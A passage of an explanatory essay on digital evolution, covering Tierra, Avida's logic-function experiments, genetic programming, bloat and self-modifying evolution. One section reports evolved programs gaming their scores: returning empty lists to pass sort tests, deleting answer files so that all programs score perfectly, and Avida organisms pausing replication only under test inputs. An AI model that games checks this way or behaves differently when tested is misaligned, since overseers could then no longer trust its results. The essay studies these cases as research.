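| Group replication | allowed shorter labels | saving |
| Cheater | intercepted a neighbour's processor | new ability |
| 22-instruction replicator | reduced both length and steps | saving |
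| Unrolled loop | reduced steps per instruction | saving |
| Oversized memory request | obtained extra processor time | new ability |
| More processors | shortened the time needed for copying | new use of an ability that Ray had supplied |

The parasite counts as a saving because it lost code and needed no new code, since the ancestor's code could already find labels in other programs. A saving can also require more complex code, as the unrolled loop did.

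The new abilities all helped programs obtain processor time or stop others from exploiting them. Ray hoped that such interactions would keep driving evolution, because each new strategy changes the environment of every other program. But he acknowledged that Tierra's programs did "no useful work". He proposed inserting pieces of practical software into their genomes and giving more processor time to programs whose inserted software ran better. This would have added an explicit fitness criterion to a system that had rewarded only replication.

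## How did complex logic functions evolve in Avida?

Avida rewards programs for useful work, much like Ray's idea. According to *Evolving Digital Ecological Networks*, Christoph Adami, Charles Ofria and C. Titus Brown created Avida at the California Institute of Technology in 1993 and gave programs extra processor time for computations such as adding two numbers. In *Digital Evolution*, Adami credits Tierra with proving that programs can evolve. He wanted a system for controlled experiments like those the biologist Richard Lenski ran on bacteria.

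### Private memory and paid work

Tierra's programs could run each other's code, but Avida's standard design prevents this by giving each organism a private memory. The organisms live on a grid. An offspring takes over its parent's square or one of the eight around it, and any organism already there dies.

As in Tierra with a slicer power of 1, each organism receives processor time in proportion to its genome length. Avida then multiplies this time by the organism's merit, which starts at 1 and grows when the organism performs logic functions. The expected rate of reproduction is therefore

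fitness = merit × genome length / steps needed to reproduce

An organism can raise its fitness by copying itself more efficiently or by earning merit.

To earn merit, it reads two strings of 32 bits, A and B, and outputs a third. If the output matches one of nine logic functions in all 32 positions, its merit goes up. A single wrong bit earns nothing, and repeating a function earns nothing more. Lenski, Ofria and colleagues (2003), in *The evolutionary origin of complex features*, used these rewards:

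| Function | The output is 1 where | Fewest NAND operations | Merit multiplied by |
|---|---|---|---|
| NOT | A is 0 | 1 | 2 |
| NAND | A and B are not both 1 | 1 | 2 |
| AND | both are 1 | 2 | 4 |
| OR_N | A is 1 or B is 0 | 2 | 4 |
| OR | at least one is 1 | 3 | 8 |
| AND_N | A is 1 and B is 0 | 3 | 8 |
| NOR | both are 0 | 4 | 16 |
| XOR | A and B differ | 4 | 16 |
| EQU | A and B are the same | 5 | 32 |

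The rewards multiply, so an organism that performs all nine functions has about 34 million (2²⁵) times the merit of one that performs none.

Only one of Avida's 26 instructions, nand, is a logic operation. To perform any other function, an organism has to combine nands with instructions that read inputs, move values between registers and output the result. EQU ("equals") needs at least five NAND operations. This is one way to build it, with four bits instead of 32:

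| Step | Operation | Result when A = 1100 and B = 1010 | Function |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A NAND B | 0111 | NAND |
| 2 | A NAND step 1 | 1011 | OR_N, with A and B exchanged |
| 3 | B NAND step 1 | 1101 | OR_N |
| 4 | step 2 NAND step 3 | 0110 | XOR |
| 5 | step 4 NAND itself | 1001 | EQU |

### Fifty populations

Lenski and colleagues started each population with 3,600 copies of a handwritten program that could replicate but not perform any logic function. It had 50 instructions, 15 for replication and 35 that did nothing. Copying errors replaced, inserted or deleted instructions, at a rate of about one mutation for every four or five offspring at first. Each run lasted for almost 16,000 of the ancestor's generations. Lenski and colleagues varied which functions earned merit:

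| Rewarded functions | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and six or seven simpler ones | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU alone | 50 | 0 |

The 360 populations were divided among 36 environments, one for each way of withholding the reward for one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, so no single function or pair had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The drop from 46% to 34% was not statistically significant.

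When only EQU earned merit, it never evolved. These populations had smaller genomes and faster generations, and they tried about 21 million different genomes on average, compared with 12 million when all nine functions earned merit, so too few attempts can't explain the failure. The difference between 23 successes and none is far too large to be due to chance. However, no successes in 50 runs is compatible with a true success rate of up to about 6%, and longer runs might have succeeded.

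The 23 successful populations reached EQU in different ways. Sixteen mutations to the ancestor could have produced it, but the lineages took between 51 and 721 steps, where a step is a generation in which an offspring differed genetically from its parent. The final step was a single mutation in 19 cases and a double mutation in the other four. The parents of the first EQU performers already performed between four and eight of the simpler functions, but no single function was common to all 23 parents.

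### One lineage in detail

Avida can record every ancestor of an organism, so Lenski and colleagues could trace one successful lineage completely. EQU appeared at step 111. Of those 111 steps, 45 raised fitness, 48 left it unchanged and 18 lowered it.

The first organism to perform EQU had 60 instructions. Lenski and colleagues replaced each of them in turn with an instruction that does nothing, and found that 35 of the replacements destroyed EQU. The organism also used 22 of these 35 instructions for simpler functions. A single mutation had completed EQU, but the function also depended on more than two dozen earlier mutations.

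Step 110 was one of the most harmful in the lineage. It destroyed the organism's ability to perform NAND and more than halved its fitness, and only two organisms ever had the resulting genome. The next mutation, at step 111, produced EQU but destroyed AND. To test whether EQU depended on step 110, the researchers reversed that step's mutation in the first organism to perform EQU, and EQU disappeared. Under the reward table, losing NAND and AND divided the organism's merit by 2 and 4, while gaining EQU multiplied it by 32, so the two steps together quadrupled its merit.

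In five of the 23 populations, the mutation just before EQU was harmful when it occurred. Reversing it eliminated EQU in three of the five.

### Physical complexity

In *Evolution of Biological Complexity*, Adami, Ofria and Collier (2000) measured an organism's physical complexity, meaning how much information its genome contains about its environment, rather than counting the functions it performs. A position in the genome contains information if changing the instruction there harms the organism, and none if any instruction would work equally well.

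For a genome of length ℓ, physical complexity is

*C* = ℓ − Σ *H*(*i*)

*H*(*i*) is the entropy of position *i*, a measure of how freely that position can vary. If *N* of the language's *D* instructions work equally well there and are equally common, *H*(*i*) = log_*D* *N*. It ranges from 0, when only one instruction works, to 1, when they all do. Take a genome of four instructions in a language that has 16:

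| Position | Instructions that work | Entropy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 4 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 16 | 1 |

The entropies add up to 1.75, so *C* = 4 − 1.75 = 2.25 instructions. Adding a position where any instruction works increases the length and the total entropy equally, so *C* stays the same. The formula treats positions as independent, although a change at one position can affect which instructions work at another.

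Physical complexity depends on the environment. Adami and colleagues give the example of a bacterium that causes respiratory disease. Its genome has a complexity of almost a million DNA letters in the nasal passages, and close to zero in most other places, where it cannot survive.

These Avida runs used a fixed genome length of 100 instructions. Complexity rose over time, apart from temporary drops after each major improvement. The drops were an artifact of the measurement. When a successful genome takes over a population, even its useless positions are briefly the same in every organism, which inflates the estimate until they vary again. A more exact method, which accounted for interactions between positions, gave an increase of 5.7 instructions across one such improvement, from 49.4 to 55.0 (figures rounded), over about 200 generations. Other calculations gave increases between 3.0 and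 6.4.

Adami and colleagues argue that complexity (*C*) must increase when the environment is fixed, the population is large and asexual, and fitness depends only on an organism's own genome. Selection then removes mutations that lose information and keeps those that gain it. They seem to overlook mutations that let less code do the same job, which can raise fitness while freeing positions to vary. Even if their argument holds, it does not imply unlimited growth. *C* can never exceed the genome's length, and Adami and colleagues expect simple environments to produce only simple genomes.

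### Who supplied the ladder?

The artificial-life researcher Russell Standish, in *Some Techniques for the Measurement of Complexity in Tierra*, objects that Avida's organisms do not interact directly, and that its designers impose a task from outside to keep evolution from stagnating. He thinks this heavily favours the accumulation of information. (Later experiments added parasites, as in *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability*.)

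A similar objection applies to the EQU experiments, because the researchers chose the goal and rewarded simpler functions on the way to it. Lenski and colleagues expected readers to say that they had "stacked the deck", and replied that evolutionary theory requires useful intermediate stages and that EQU never evolved without them. They were testing whether random mutation and selection can assemble a feature that depends on dozens of coordinated instructions, not whether a population would develop its own goals.

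This is a good answer to a question about biology, but for programs that are supposed to improve without guidance, the rewards are a large part of the explanation. Nobody told the organisms how to perform EQU, and the code they evolved varied widely. The researchers still had to know which functions were worth rewarding and roughly how hard each one was. In the five-step construction of EQU above, every intermediate result would earn merit if the organism output it. The 360 populations show that EQU can evolve with a few rewards missing, but each of those environments rewarded at least six simpler functions. The lineage that Lenski and colleagues traced performed all nine rewarded functions from step 306 onwards, so it could then gain fitness only by replicating more efficiently.

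The size of the rewards mattered too. *The effects of low-impact mutations in digital organisms* reports that no new functions evolved when each one raised fitness by about 7.5% or less. About half the functions evolved when the gain was 20%, and all did with Avida's usual rewards, which at least double fitness. Copying errors may partly explain why small rewards failed. Those runs had 0.85 mutations per 100-instruction genome. EQU typically needed 28 instructions in the 2003 experiments, and at this rate about a fifth of offspring would have a mutation in at least one of them. A 7.5% gain could not make up for losing the function that often, although simpler functions need less code and would be lost less often.

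### Do harmful steps help?

One lineage can show that a harmful mutation was necessary for a particular version of EQU, but not that such mutations help in general. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested the general claim in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones* by comparing ordinary populations with ones in which they blocked harmful mutations. The ordinary populations reached significantly higher fitness in the long run. Some harmful mutations had led them across fitness valleys, where every available step lowers fitness even though better genomes lie beyond.

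When Covert and colleagues blocked neutral mutations instead, populations partly made up for the loss with pairs of mutations, one harmful and one that offset its harm. The benefit of harmful mutations persisted when organisms could recombine their genomes, but shrank or vanished when the mutation rate was much higher or lower. Covert writes in a blog post that nobody can predict which harmful mutation will be useful.

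*Identifying potentiating events in evolutionary search using replay experiments* (Ferguson and Lalejini, 2026) explains how to find out when an outcome became likely. The experimenter saves copies of a population at different times, restarts evolution many times from each copy with new random numbers, and counts how often the outcome recurs. If a function evolves in 2 of 50 restarts from generation 1,000 but in 30 of 50 from generation 1,001, something in that one generation must have made the function much more likely to evolve, even if no organism could yet perform it.

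Researchers have used replays in Avida to study harmful mutations, recovery from near-extinction and the evolution of learning by association. Ferguson and Lalejini's own example comes from genetic programming, which evolves programs to solve a set problem. They found that a population's chance of eventually succeeding could rise without a corresponding rise in its fitness, so fitness can be a poor guide to whether a population is getting closer to a solution.

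### Small and large populations

Harmful mutations spread more easily in small populations, where chance has more influence than selection. LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, evolved populations of 10 to 10,000 organisms for 250,000 generations from a starting program of 15 instructions. The smallest and largest populations evolved the longest genomes, with medians of 35 and 36 instructions.

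In Avida, small populations accumulated slightly harmful insertions, and some of this extra code later became useful. Large populations produced enough mutations to include rare insertions that were beneficial from the start. The surviving populations of ten organisms evolved a median of four logic functions, compared with one in populations of 1,000 or 10,000 and none at the sizes in between.

But 47 of the 100 populations of ten organisms died out, usually after their genomes had grown and accumulated too many harmful mutations, and the medians exclude them. Small populations also lost their advantage when LaBar and Adami made deletions nine times as common as insertions, as they tend to be in bacteria, though large populations still evolved new functions.

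### Changing the rewards

In *Evolution takes multiple paths to evolvability when facing environmental change*, Kumawat, Lalejini and colleagues (2024) alternated populations between two environments. Each environment rewarded three functions and penalised the three that the other rewarded. After 30,000 generations, they took the most common genome from each population, generated all of its roughly three million single and double mutants, and counted those perfectly adapted to the other environment.

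The median was about 45,800 when the environment switched every 30 generations, and about 4,600 when it switched every 300. When the environment never changed, the median was at most one. Random changes among 64 environments gave a median of only 16, so the changes had to be predictable to produce a high median. Populations in alternating environments had evolved genomes in which one or two mutations could restore a set of functions that their ancestors had needed.

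Kumawat and colleagues moved the evolved organisms to an environment with 127 new functions. Organisms from alternating environments adapted faster than the others only if their mutation rate had also been free to evolve.

The severity of the changes also matters. Canino-Koning, Wiser and Ofria (2019), in *Fluctuating environments select for short-term phenotypic variation leading to long-term exploration*, found that populations in harshly changing environments switched most readily between familiar sets of functions, while those that had experienced milder changes adapted better to entirely new environments. Harsh changes repeatedly killed off much of the population, leaving less genetic variety for later evolution.

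These effects may not carry over to other systems. *The variability of evolvability* (2025) compared many fitness landscapes, which describe how fitness depends on the genome, in a model where organisms develop patterns such as stripes. Changing environments made populations more evolvable on some landscapes but not others, and the pattern of selection alone was not enough to predict which.

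## What can genetic programming write, and where does it stall?

An Avida organism has to copy itself before it can receive any reward, and mutations often break the copying. In genetic programming, the surrounding system does the copying, and a program only has to do well on a problem the user sets. Genetic programming therefore combines blind variation with explicit fitness. The computer scientist John Koza set out the standard method in a 1992 book. His examples in *Genetic programming as a means for programming computers by natural selection* (1994) range from logic functions to an equation from economics.

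### One generation, worked through

Koza's programs are trees. Each branching point holds a function, and each leaf holds an input or a constant. The formula (x + 1) − 0, for example, has a subtraction at the root, with x + 1 on one side and 0 on the other. You can replace any subtree with any other, and the program will still run.

The website of Koza's company demonstrates the method in *Example of a Run of Genetic Programming*. The goal is a formula that matches x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and 1. The user supplies the building blocks, which are x, numerical constants and the four arithmetic operations. (Division by zero returns 1, so that no tree can crash.) The score is the area between the formula's curve and the target curve, so lower is better. The run starts with four random trees:

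| Tree | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A | (x + 1) − 0 | 0.67 |
| B | (x × x) + 1 | 1.00 |
| C | 2 + 0 | 1.70 |
| D | equivalent to x | 2.67 |

(The website gives 1.67 for C, but the area comes to 1.70.)

The system then picks parents at random, favouring those with lower errors. A common method is tournament selection, which draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them. In this example, D is never picked, and the other trees produce the next generation in three ways:

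1. Reproduction copies A unchanged.
2. Mutation replaces a random subtree of C, the constant 2, with a new random subtree, x ÷ x.
3. Crossover swaps a random subtree of A, x + 1, with a random subtree of B, one of its two x's.

| Origin | Formula | Error |
|---|---|---|
| A, copied | (x + 1) − 0 | 0.67 |
| C, mutated | (x ÷ x) + 0 | 1.00 |
| A, with x from B | x − 0 | 2.67 |
| B, with x + 1 from A | ((x + 1) × x) + 1 | 0 |

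The last formula equals x² + x + 1, so the run stops. Real runs take much longer and use thousands or millions of programs. Crossover typically produces about 90% of the offspring and mutation only about 1%.

### Designs and repairs

Koza and his collaborators later evolved designs for analog electrical circuits, some of which did the same job as circuits engineers had patented. Their 2003 book has the subtitle *Routine Human-Competitive Machine Intelligence*. The user still had to specify what each circuit should do and how to score the candidates.

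Genetic programming has also repaired existing software. In *The Evolution of Automated Software Repair*, Le Goues, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) look back on GenProg, their system for fixing bugs in C programs. The user supplies tests, including some that fail because of the bug, and a candidate repair's fitness depends on the tests it passes. GenProg only copies, deletes and rearranges code already in the program, on the assumption that the code needed for a repair is probably there.

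Most of GenProg's repairs change only one or two lines, which is often enough because most bugs are small. It fixed a bug in the directory software OpenLDAP by deleting a loop that checked very large request tags. This limited tags to 127, but OpenLDAP defines only 30 tags, so nothing changed in practice. Another repair closed a security hole in the web language PHP but disabled single-character replacement in text. When the researchers replayed 12,000 past requests, the share with altered output was not statistically different from zero.

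Later work used similar methods to make programs faster or more energy-efficient. These successes all start from human-written code that mostly works. Schulte and colleagues found that many small changes to such code leave it working.

### Programs from scratch

Writing a whole program is harder. *GP and LLMs for Program Synthesis* (Hernandez, Saini and colleagues, 2025) tested this with PushGP, which evolves sequences of instructions instead of trees, on PSB2, a set of 25 problems from coding competitions and programming courses. Each run had a population of 1,000 and lasted up to 1,200 generations, or about 1.2 million programs. PushGP received 200 example inputs with their correct outputs. A run counted as successful only if its program got all of these right, as well as 2,000 examples not used in selection.

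PushGP solved 17 of the 25 problems at least once in 100 runs, but it solved only five of them in more than half the runs. On the other twelve, its success rate was 19% or lower.

Part of this performance comes from a better way of choosing parents. Adding up a program's errors over all examples favours programs that are mediocre everywhere. Lexicase selection instead takes the examples in a random order and keeps only the programs that do best on the first one. It then keeps the best of those on the second, and so on, until one program is left. Suppose three programs have these errors:

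| Program | Example 1 | Example 2 | Example 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0 | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| Q | 2 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| R | 9 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

Q has the lowest total, so it wins every tournament it enters. Lexicase selection picks P as the parent whenever example 1 comes first, and R whenever example 2 comes first. Programs that fully solve part of the problem can therefore pass on their code.

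In *Lexicase Selection at Scale* (2022), lexicase selection succeeded in 43 of 50 runs on one problem from an older benchmark and 20 of 50 on another. None of the methods it was compared with did significantly better. On PSB2, standard lexicase selection solved 13 problems, and a version that uses a random subset of the examples in each generation solved 17, according to earlier work cited by Hernandez and colleagues. Using fewer examples saves computing time, which can be used to run more generations.

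### How language models compare

Hernandez and colleagues also gave the problems to GPT-4o, a language model from OpenAI, and asked for 100 independent answers to each. The table shows successes out of 100 for some of the problems:

| Problem | PushGP, examples only | GPT-4o, examples only | GPT-4o, examples and description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fizz Buzz | 82 | 100 | 100 |
| Substitution Cipher | 77 | 29 | 97 |
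| Twitter | 56 | 11 | 11 |
| Coin Sums | 17 | 0 | 76 |
| Camel Case | 1 | 95 | 100 |
| Spin Words | 0 | 52 | 100 |
| Indices of Substring | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Problems solved at least once, of 25 | 17 | 15 | 18 |

PushGP solved slightly more problems than GPT-4o when both had the same information. When GPT-4o was also given a written description, it solved one more problem than PushGP and was usually far more reliable. Together they solved 23 problems. PushGP solved five that GPT-4o never did, although it rarely succeeded on them.

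The comparison uses a version of GPT-4o from August 2024, so it probably understates what current language models can do. It also leaves out the resources used to train GPT-4o. GPT-4o had learned from a great deal of human-written code, while PushGP started each run from random programs.

### No credit for half a program

One reason genetic programming can stall is that partial progress may not improve a program's score. In the Spin Words problem, a program must reverse every word of five or more letters in a line of text. To do this, it has to split the text into words, measure them, reverse the long ones and rejoin them all. A program that splits and measures the words but outputs nothing scores no better than one that does nothing. However, a program that returns the text unchanged is correct whenever every word has fewer than five letters.

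The same difficulty arose in Avida, where EQU never evolved unless simpler functions also earned merit. Lexicase selection only partly helps, because it rewards a program that solves some of the examples but not one that contains half the code needed to solve all of them.

### Bloat

Evolved programs also tend to fill up with useless code, which researchers call bloat. In *Long-Term Evolution of Genetic Programming Populations* (2017), William Langdon of University College London evolved trees for the 6-multiplexer, a logic function in which two input bits select one of four others as the output. He let the runs continue long after they had solved the problem. One tree from generation 400 had 15,495 instructions, of which only 111 could affect the output.

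A long-standing explanation for why evolved programs grow is that useless code protects useful code from crossover. If a tree has 100 useful instructions and 100 useless ones, a randomly placed crossover hits useful code about half the time. With 9,900 useless instructions, it hits useful code about 1% of the time. Larger trees therefore have more offspring that work as well as they do.

Langdon's results fit this explanation. In a typical run, 6,695 offspring scored worse than their parents even though both parents had perfect scores. In 90% of these cases, the parent that supplied the root of the tree was smaller than average.

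Much of the protection came from subtrees that always gave the same output. For example, "x and not x" is false whatever x is. If one input to an "and" is always false, the output is always false too, so crossover can usually change the code that feeds the other input without any effect. After the whole population first reached a perfect score, 99.6% of offspring differed from their parents only in code beneath such constants.

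Langdon suggests that bloat has a rough limit. Once trees are so large that crossover hardly ever damages the useful core, selection no longer favours further growth, and sizes drift up and down at random. He estimates the limit as

tree size ≈ population size × size of the useful core

For a population of 500 and a core of 497 instructions, the predicted limit on tree size is about 250,000 instructions. Trees often grew far beyond this limit in his longest runs, but they later shrank again.

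In the worked example, crossover combined two useful parts. Langdon saw no sign that his populations evolved reusable building blocks of this kind. A subtree that is useful in one program may be useless or harmful in another, where different functions act on its output. Hernandez and colleagues chose the PushGP settings that had performed best in earlier work, and those settings use no crossover.

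### Changes that never reach the output

Even a change to code that runs may not affect the program's output, because most operations lose information. For example, 3 + 5 and 2 + 6 both give 8, so replacing one with the other doesn't affect later operations. In a deep tree, the effect of a change has to pass through many such operations to reach the root, and any of them may cancel it. Langdon calls this failed disruption propagation.

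In *Failed Disruption Propagation in Integer Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2022) evolved ten trees to compute the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the previous two. After 1,000 generations, the trees had between 771 and 131,159 nodes. He replaced the value at every node with a random integer, one node at a time, for each of 20 test cases. The output did not change in 99.7% of the 9,743,720 trials.

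Some disruptions that added only 1 to a value stopped at the same point in every test case. About a fifth of these ended at a multiplication by zero. The size of the change hardly mattered, since anything times zero is zero. The others ended at a function that looks up earlier results and returns a default value if the request is invalid.

The share of disruptions that survive falls exponentially with depth *d*, at a rate between e^(−*d*/3) and e^(−*d*/5):

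| Levels to pass through | Surviving, fastest decline | Surviving, slowest decline |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 19% | 37% |
| 10 | 4% | 14% |
| 20 | 0.1% | 2% |

Langdon concludes that most mutations and crossovers more than about five to seven levels deep in a program have no effect on its fitness. Neutral changes can help a population explore, but nearly all changes at this depth are neutral, so selection can't favour a first step towards something useful over a change that does nothing. Langdon proposes measuring fitness closer to where the changes occur, or evolving programs with an open, sponge-like structure in which most of the code is near an input or output.

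### A million generations

These problems slow evolution but don't necessarily stop it. *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions* (Langdon and Banzhaf, 2019) evolved formulas to match x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². Because the score was an average error, it could always improve by a tiny amount. In ten runs with populations of 4,000 trees, the best score improved between 389 and 3,583 times, although improvements became rarer. All ten runs ended within 12,000 generations because a tree reached the limit of 15 million nodes. Runs with only 48 trees could continue for up to a million generations and produced trees of almost 400 million nodes.

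The improvements had modest results. The target equals (x × x × x − x) × (x × x × x − x), a tree of just 15 nodes with no constants. Nine of the ten larger runs still ended with average errors between about 0.00003 and 0.0007, and only the tenth came within a billionth.

In *Long-Term Evolution Experiment with Genetic Programming*, Langdon and Banzhaf (2022) report programs of more than 2 billion instructions, nested 20,000 levels deep. They again saw continued innovation, and conclude that the programs' depth limited it. In *Long Term Evolution Experiments with Linear Genetic Programming*, Langdon (2026) evolved programs that are lists of instructions to predict a chaotic series of numbers. These runs typically still produced hundreds of improvements late in their 100,000 generations. The runs did not plateau completely, but they kept refining solutions to one fixed problem.

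### When the score rewards the wrong thing

A run can also reach a perfect score without solving the problem. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects researchers' first-hand accounts of such cases. In one, GenProg was meant to repair a faulty sorting program, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which passed because it has no numbers out of order.

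In another experiment, the researchers scored each program by how closely its output matched the correct output, which they had stored in files. One program deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every program a perfect score.

More tests of the same kind would not have exposed the empty list, because it passes any test that checks only the order. This problem differs from overfitting, where a program passes the tests it was selected on but fails on new ones. Testing on unseen examples, as in the PSB2 experiments, guards against overfitting only if the measure is sound.

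Selection favours any available change that raises the measurement, including changes the researchers didn't intend, which often take fewer edits. Returning an empty list takes a small edit, for example, while repairing the sort may take several coordinated ones. Lehman and colleagues compare this to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people optimise for it. They think mismatches between the measure and the intended goal are probably the most common way digital evolution surprises researchers.

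A measurement can go wrong even when evolution isn't meant to optimize it. Charles Ofria, one of Avida's creators, wanted to study mutational robustness separately from improvements in replication. He set the system to pause at each mutation, time how quickly the mutant copied itself alone in a separate test environment, and delete it if it was faster than its parent. Replication rates stayed constant at first, but then began to rise.

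The test environment always supplied the same inputs. Some of the organisms that evolved stopped replicating when they received those inputs, so they passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main population. This required no foresight, because the test removed mutants that replicated quickly during it and left any fast mutants that happened to respond differently to its inputs.

Ofria then drew the test inputs from the same random distribution as the normal ones, but replication rates still rose. Certain tasks sped up an organism's replication, and some organisms now performed them only part of the time. An organism that performed them half the time had a 50% chance of passing the test. He finally solved the problem by tracking replication rates along each lineage and removing any organism that would have replicated faster than its ancestors.

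## Can evolution improve its own way of varying programs?

In Koza's method, crossover and mutation work the same way from the first generation to the last, even though most of the changes they make are harmful or have no effect. If offspring also inherited the procedure that made them, programs with better procedures might have better descendants. Selection would then improve these procedures as well as the programs, and each better procedure might help find the next.

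In his 1987 diploma thesis at the Technical University of Munich, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed using evolution to improve how programs evolve. He argued that no small set of algorithms captures the essence of learning, because a learner needs many strategies for different circumstances. He therefore applied genetic programming to itself. One level evolves programs for a task, the next evolves methods for evolving those programs, and further levels evolve the methods used below them.

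Each added level can require much more computation. The obvious way to score a method is to run it and see how good its programs are. If one run tests 1,000 programs, comparing 100 methods takes 100,000 tests, and comparing 100 ways of evolving such methods takes at least 10 million.

### A second population

Bruce Edmonds avoided nested runs by evolving the programs and their variation operators side by side. Edmonds (2001), in *Meta-Genetic Programming*, represents each operator as a tree that acts on two parent trees, each with one randomly chosen node. Suppose the parents are x × 3, with the 3 chosen, and x + 1, with the 1 chosen. Three simple operators would then give these results:

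| Operator | Offspring |
|---|---|
| Return the first parent | x × 3 |
| Graft the chosen part of the first parent onto the chosen place in the second | x + 3 |
| Graft the whole second parent onto its own chosen place | x + (x + 1) |

The middle operator is half of an ordinary crossover. The last one makes programs longer, and an operator that contains several grafts can make them grow very quickly.

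Edmonds's first trials failed because the operators destroyed the variety among the programs. He discovered this by applying 200 random operators to a population of 10,000 programs. The average score rose only from 4.01 to 4.06, slightly less than selection alone would have achieved, and the programs became more alike. Operators equivalent to half a crossover lowered scores by about 2% on average but preserved variety well. Edmonds then removed some building blocks from the operator language so that operators started from the root of each parent instead of a random node.

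### How an operator earns credit

An operator's basic score was the average ratio of the offspring's fitness to that of the parents. Suppose an operator acts on five pairs of parents that all score 10, and the offspring score 8, 9, 9, 9 and 12, giving an average ratio of 0.94. An operator that only copies parents gets exactly 1, so it ranks higher, even though the first operator produced the improvement that the search needs.

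Copying operators took over quickly until Edmonds heavily discounted their scores. He also gave new operators a score of 1, averaged scores over three generations, and ranked operators to magnify the tiny differences between them.

The scores were still noisy. With 200 operators producing 600 programs per generation, each operator acted about nine times in three generations on average. An operator that makes a major improvement once in 50 uses has an 83% chance of making none in nine. Credit can also come too late. In Avida, some harmful mutations were necessary for EQU, but under Edmonds's scheme they would have counted against the operator that made them. He suggested also crediting operators for preserving variety and for occasional large gains.

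Edmonds tested the method on a logic problem in which a program must report whether an odd number of its four inputs are 1. The best of 14 runs found a perfect program after 36 generations, while the best of 14 runs of ordinary genetic programming took 93. The method also needed fewer evaluations, 28,800 against 55,800, even counting those spent on operators. But the best runs are weak evidence of how the two methods typically compare.

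In the 14 runs, scores with evolved operators rose steadily and then stopped, while ordinary genetic programming kept improving, though more and more slowly. These results suggest that Edmonds was mistaken in an earlier report, based on six runs of each kind, when he thought that evolving the operators largely kept progress from levelling off as it does in ordinary genetic programming.

Progress also ended when programs reached their depth limit, after about 30 generations in one run. By then, the operators had settled into combinations that amounted to copying. For example, grafting the whole of one parent onto the root of the other returns the first parent unchanged.

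### Programs that make their own children

In autoconstructive evolution, a method the computer scientist Lee Spector developed, each program contains the procedure for making its own children. The method needs no separate formula for assigning credit, because a procedure spreads if the children it makes go on to reproduce. The credit is still delayed, since a program becomes a parent by doing well on the problem, whether or not it is good at making children.

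Spector designed the programming language Push partly for this purpose. Push keeps a separate stack for each type of data, and instructions take items from the top of a stack and put results back on top. The program `2 3 integer_add`, for instance, leaves 5 on the integer stack. If the stack holds only one number, the addition does nothing, so a mutation that removes the 3 doesn't crash the program. Code is also a type of data, so a program can edit code much as it edits numbers.

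Pushpop, an early autoconstructive system, produced a potential child each time it ran a program on a test case. Programs could choose their own mates and use their mates' code to solve the problem, which often made the solutions hard to understand. Pushpop solved only fairly simple problems, such as finding the formula 5x² + x − 2.

Spector, McPhee and colleagues (2016), in *Evolution Evolves with Autoconstruction*, introduced a more capable system called AutoDoG, which separates reproduction from problem solving. A reproduction step works as follows:

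1. Lexicase selection picks two parents.
2. The system puts both genomes on a stack and runs one of the parents. Instructions that would read the problem's inputs do nothing, and certain instructions that return constants during testing now return random values.
3. The running program builds a child's genome. It can copy pieces from either parent, delete or duplicate genes, or replace them with random ones.
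4. The system tests the child by running it several times, with itself as its mate. The resulting grandchildren must differ from the child and from each other, and they must not all differ from the child by the same amount.
5. If the child passes, it joins the population, and the system discards the grandchildren. If it fails, a new random program takes the same test. If that fails too, an empty genome takes its place.

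Without the test in step 4, a fairly good program that made exact copies of itself could fill the population with clones and end evolution. The designers could have mutated the clones, but then programs would have gained little by evolving their own ways of varying their children. Spector and colleagues acknowledge that the test requires a program to produce varied children but doesn't require those children to differ in how they produce children of their own.

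### From 5% to 75%

AutoDoG's main test was Replace Space With Newline, in which a program must print a text with every space changed to a line break and count the characters that are not spaces or line breaks. AutoDoG solved it in 5–10% of runs, compared with about 50% for the best earlier results with hand-designed operators.

Spector and colleagues examined one successful AutoDoG run in detail. Half of the differences between parent and child were below 20 edits, but some reached nearly 2,500. In a comparable run with standard operators, the amount of change stayed fairly constant. Clusters of programs in the AutoDoG run steadily lengthened or shortened their offspring, which suggests that they had different ways of reproducing. The solution descended from a random program that the system had inserted in generation 91 because another program's child had failed the test.

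A year later, Spector and Moscovici (2017), in *Recent Developments in Autoconstructive Evolution*, described autoconstruction as like genetic programming, "but harder and less successful", then reported a large improvement. They had made three changes:

- They gave programs ready-made instructions for mutating and recombining whole genomes.
- After each reproduction, the system deleted genes at random, normally at a rate of 0.1. They called this entropy. A lineage that only copied itself would lose more than half its genome within seven generations.
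- Parent selection favoured programs from younger lineages.

The following table compares the results with those of hand-designed operators. Mirror Image asks whether one list of numbers is the reverse of another.

| Method | Replace Space With Newline | Mirror Image |
|---|---|---|
| AutoDoG, 2016 | 5–10% | not reported |
| Autoconstruction, 2017 (20 runs) | 75% | 80% |
| Older hand-designed operators (100 runs) | 58% | 87% |
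| UMAD, hand-designed (100 runs) | 87% | 100% |

The last two rows come from *Program Synthesis using Uniform Mutation by Addition and Deletion* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2018). UMAD adds random genes throughout a genome, then deletes some genes from the result. With only 20 runs, a success rate of 75% is compatible with a true rate from about 51% to 91%, so autoconstruction may have been as good as either set of hand-designed operators on the first problem. Spector and Moscovici called their results preliminary.

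They also reported three solutions to String Differences, a problem that ordinary genetic programming had not solved despite many attempts, but did not say how many runs this took. The reported solutions are hard to reconcile with the 2018 paper, which Spector co-wrote. That paper leaves out four problems from the same benchmark, including String Differences, because nobody had solved them.

The first solution to String Differences made its children by adding random genes at a rate of about 0.092, close to the rate at which entropy deleted them. This is almost the same as one version of UMAD, which adds genes at a rate of 0.09 and deletes them at 0.1. Evolution had found a good setting, but people had supplied the operator.

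### Mutation rates that are too low

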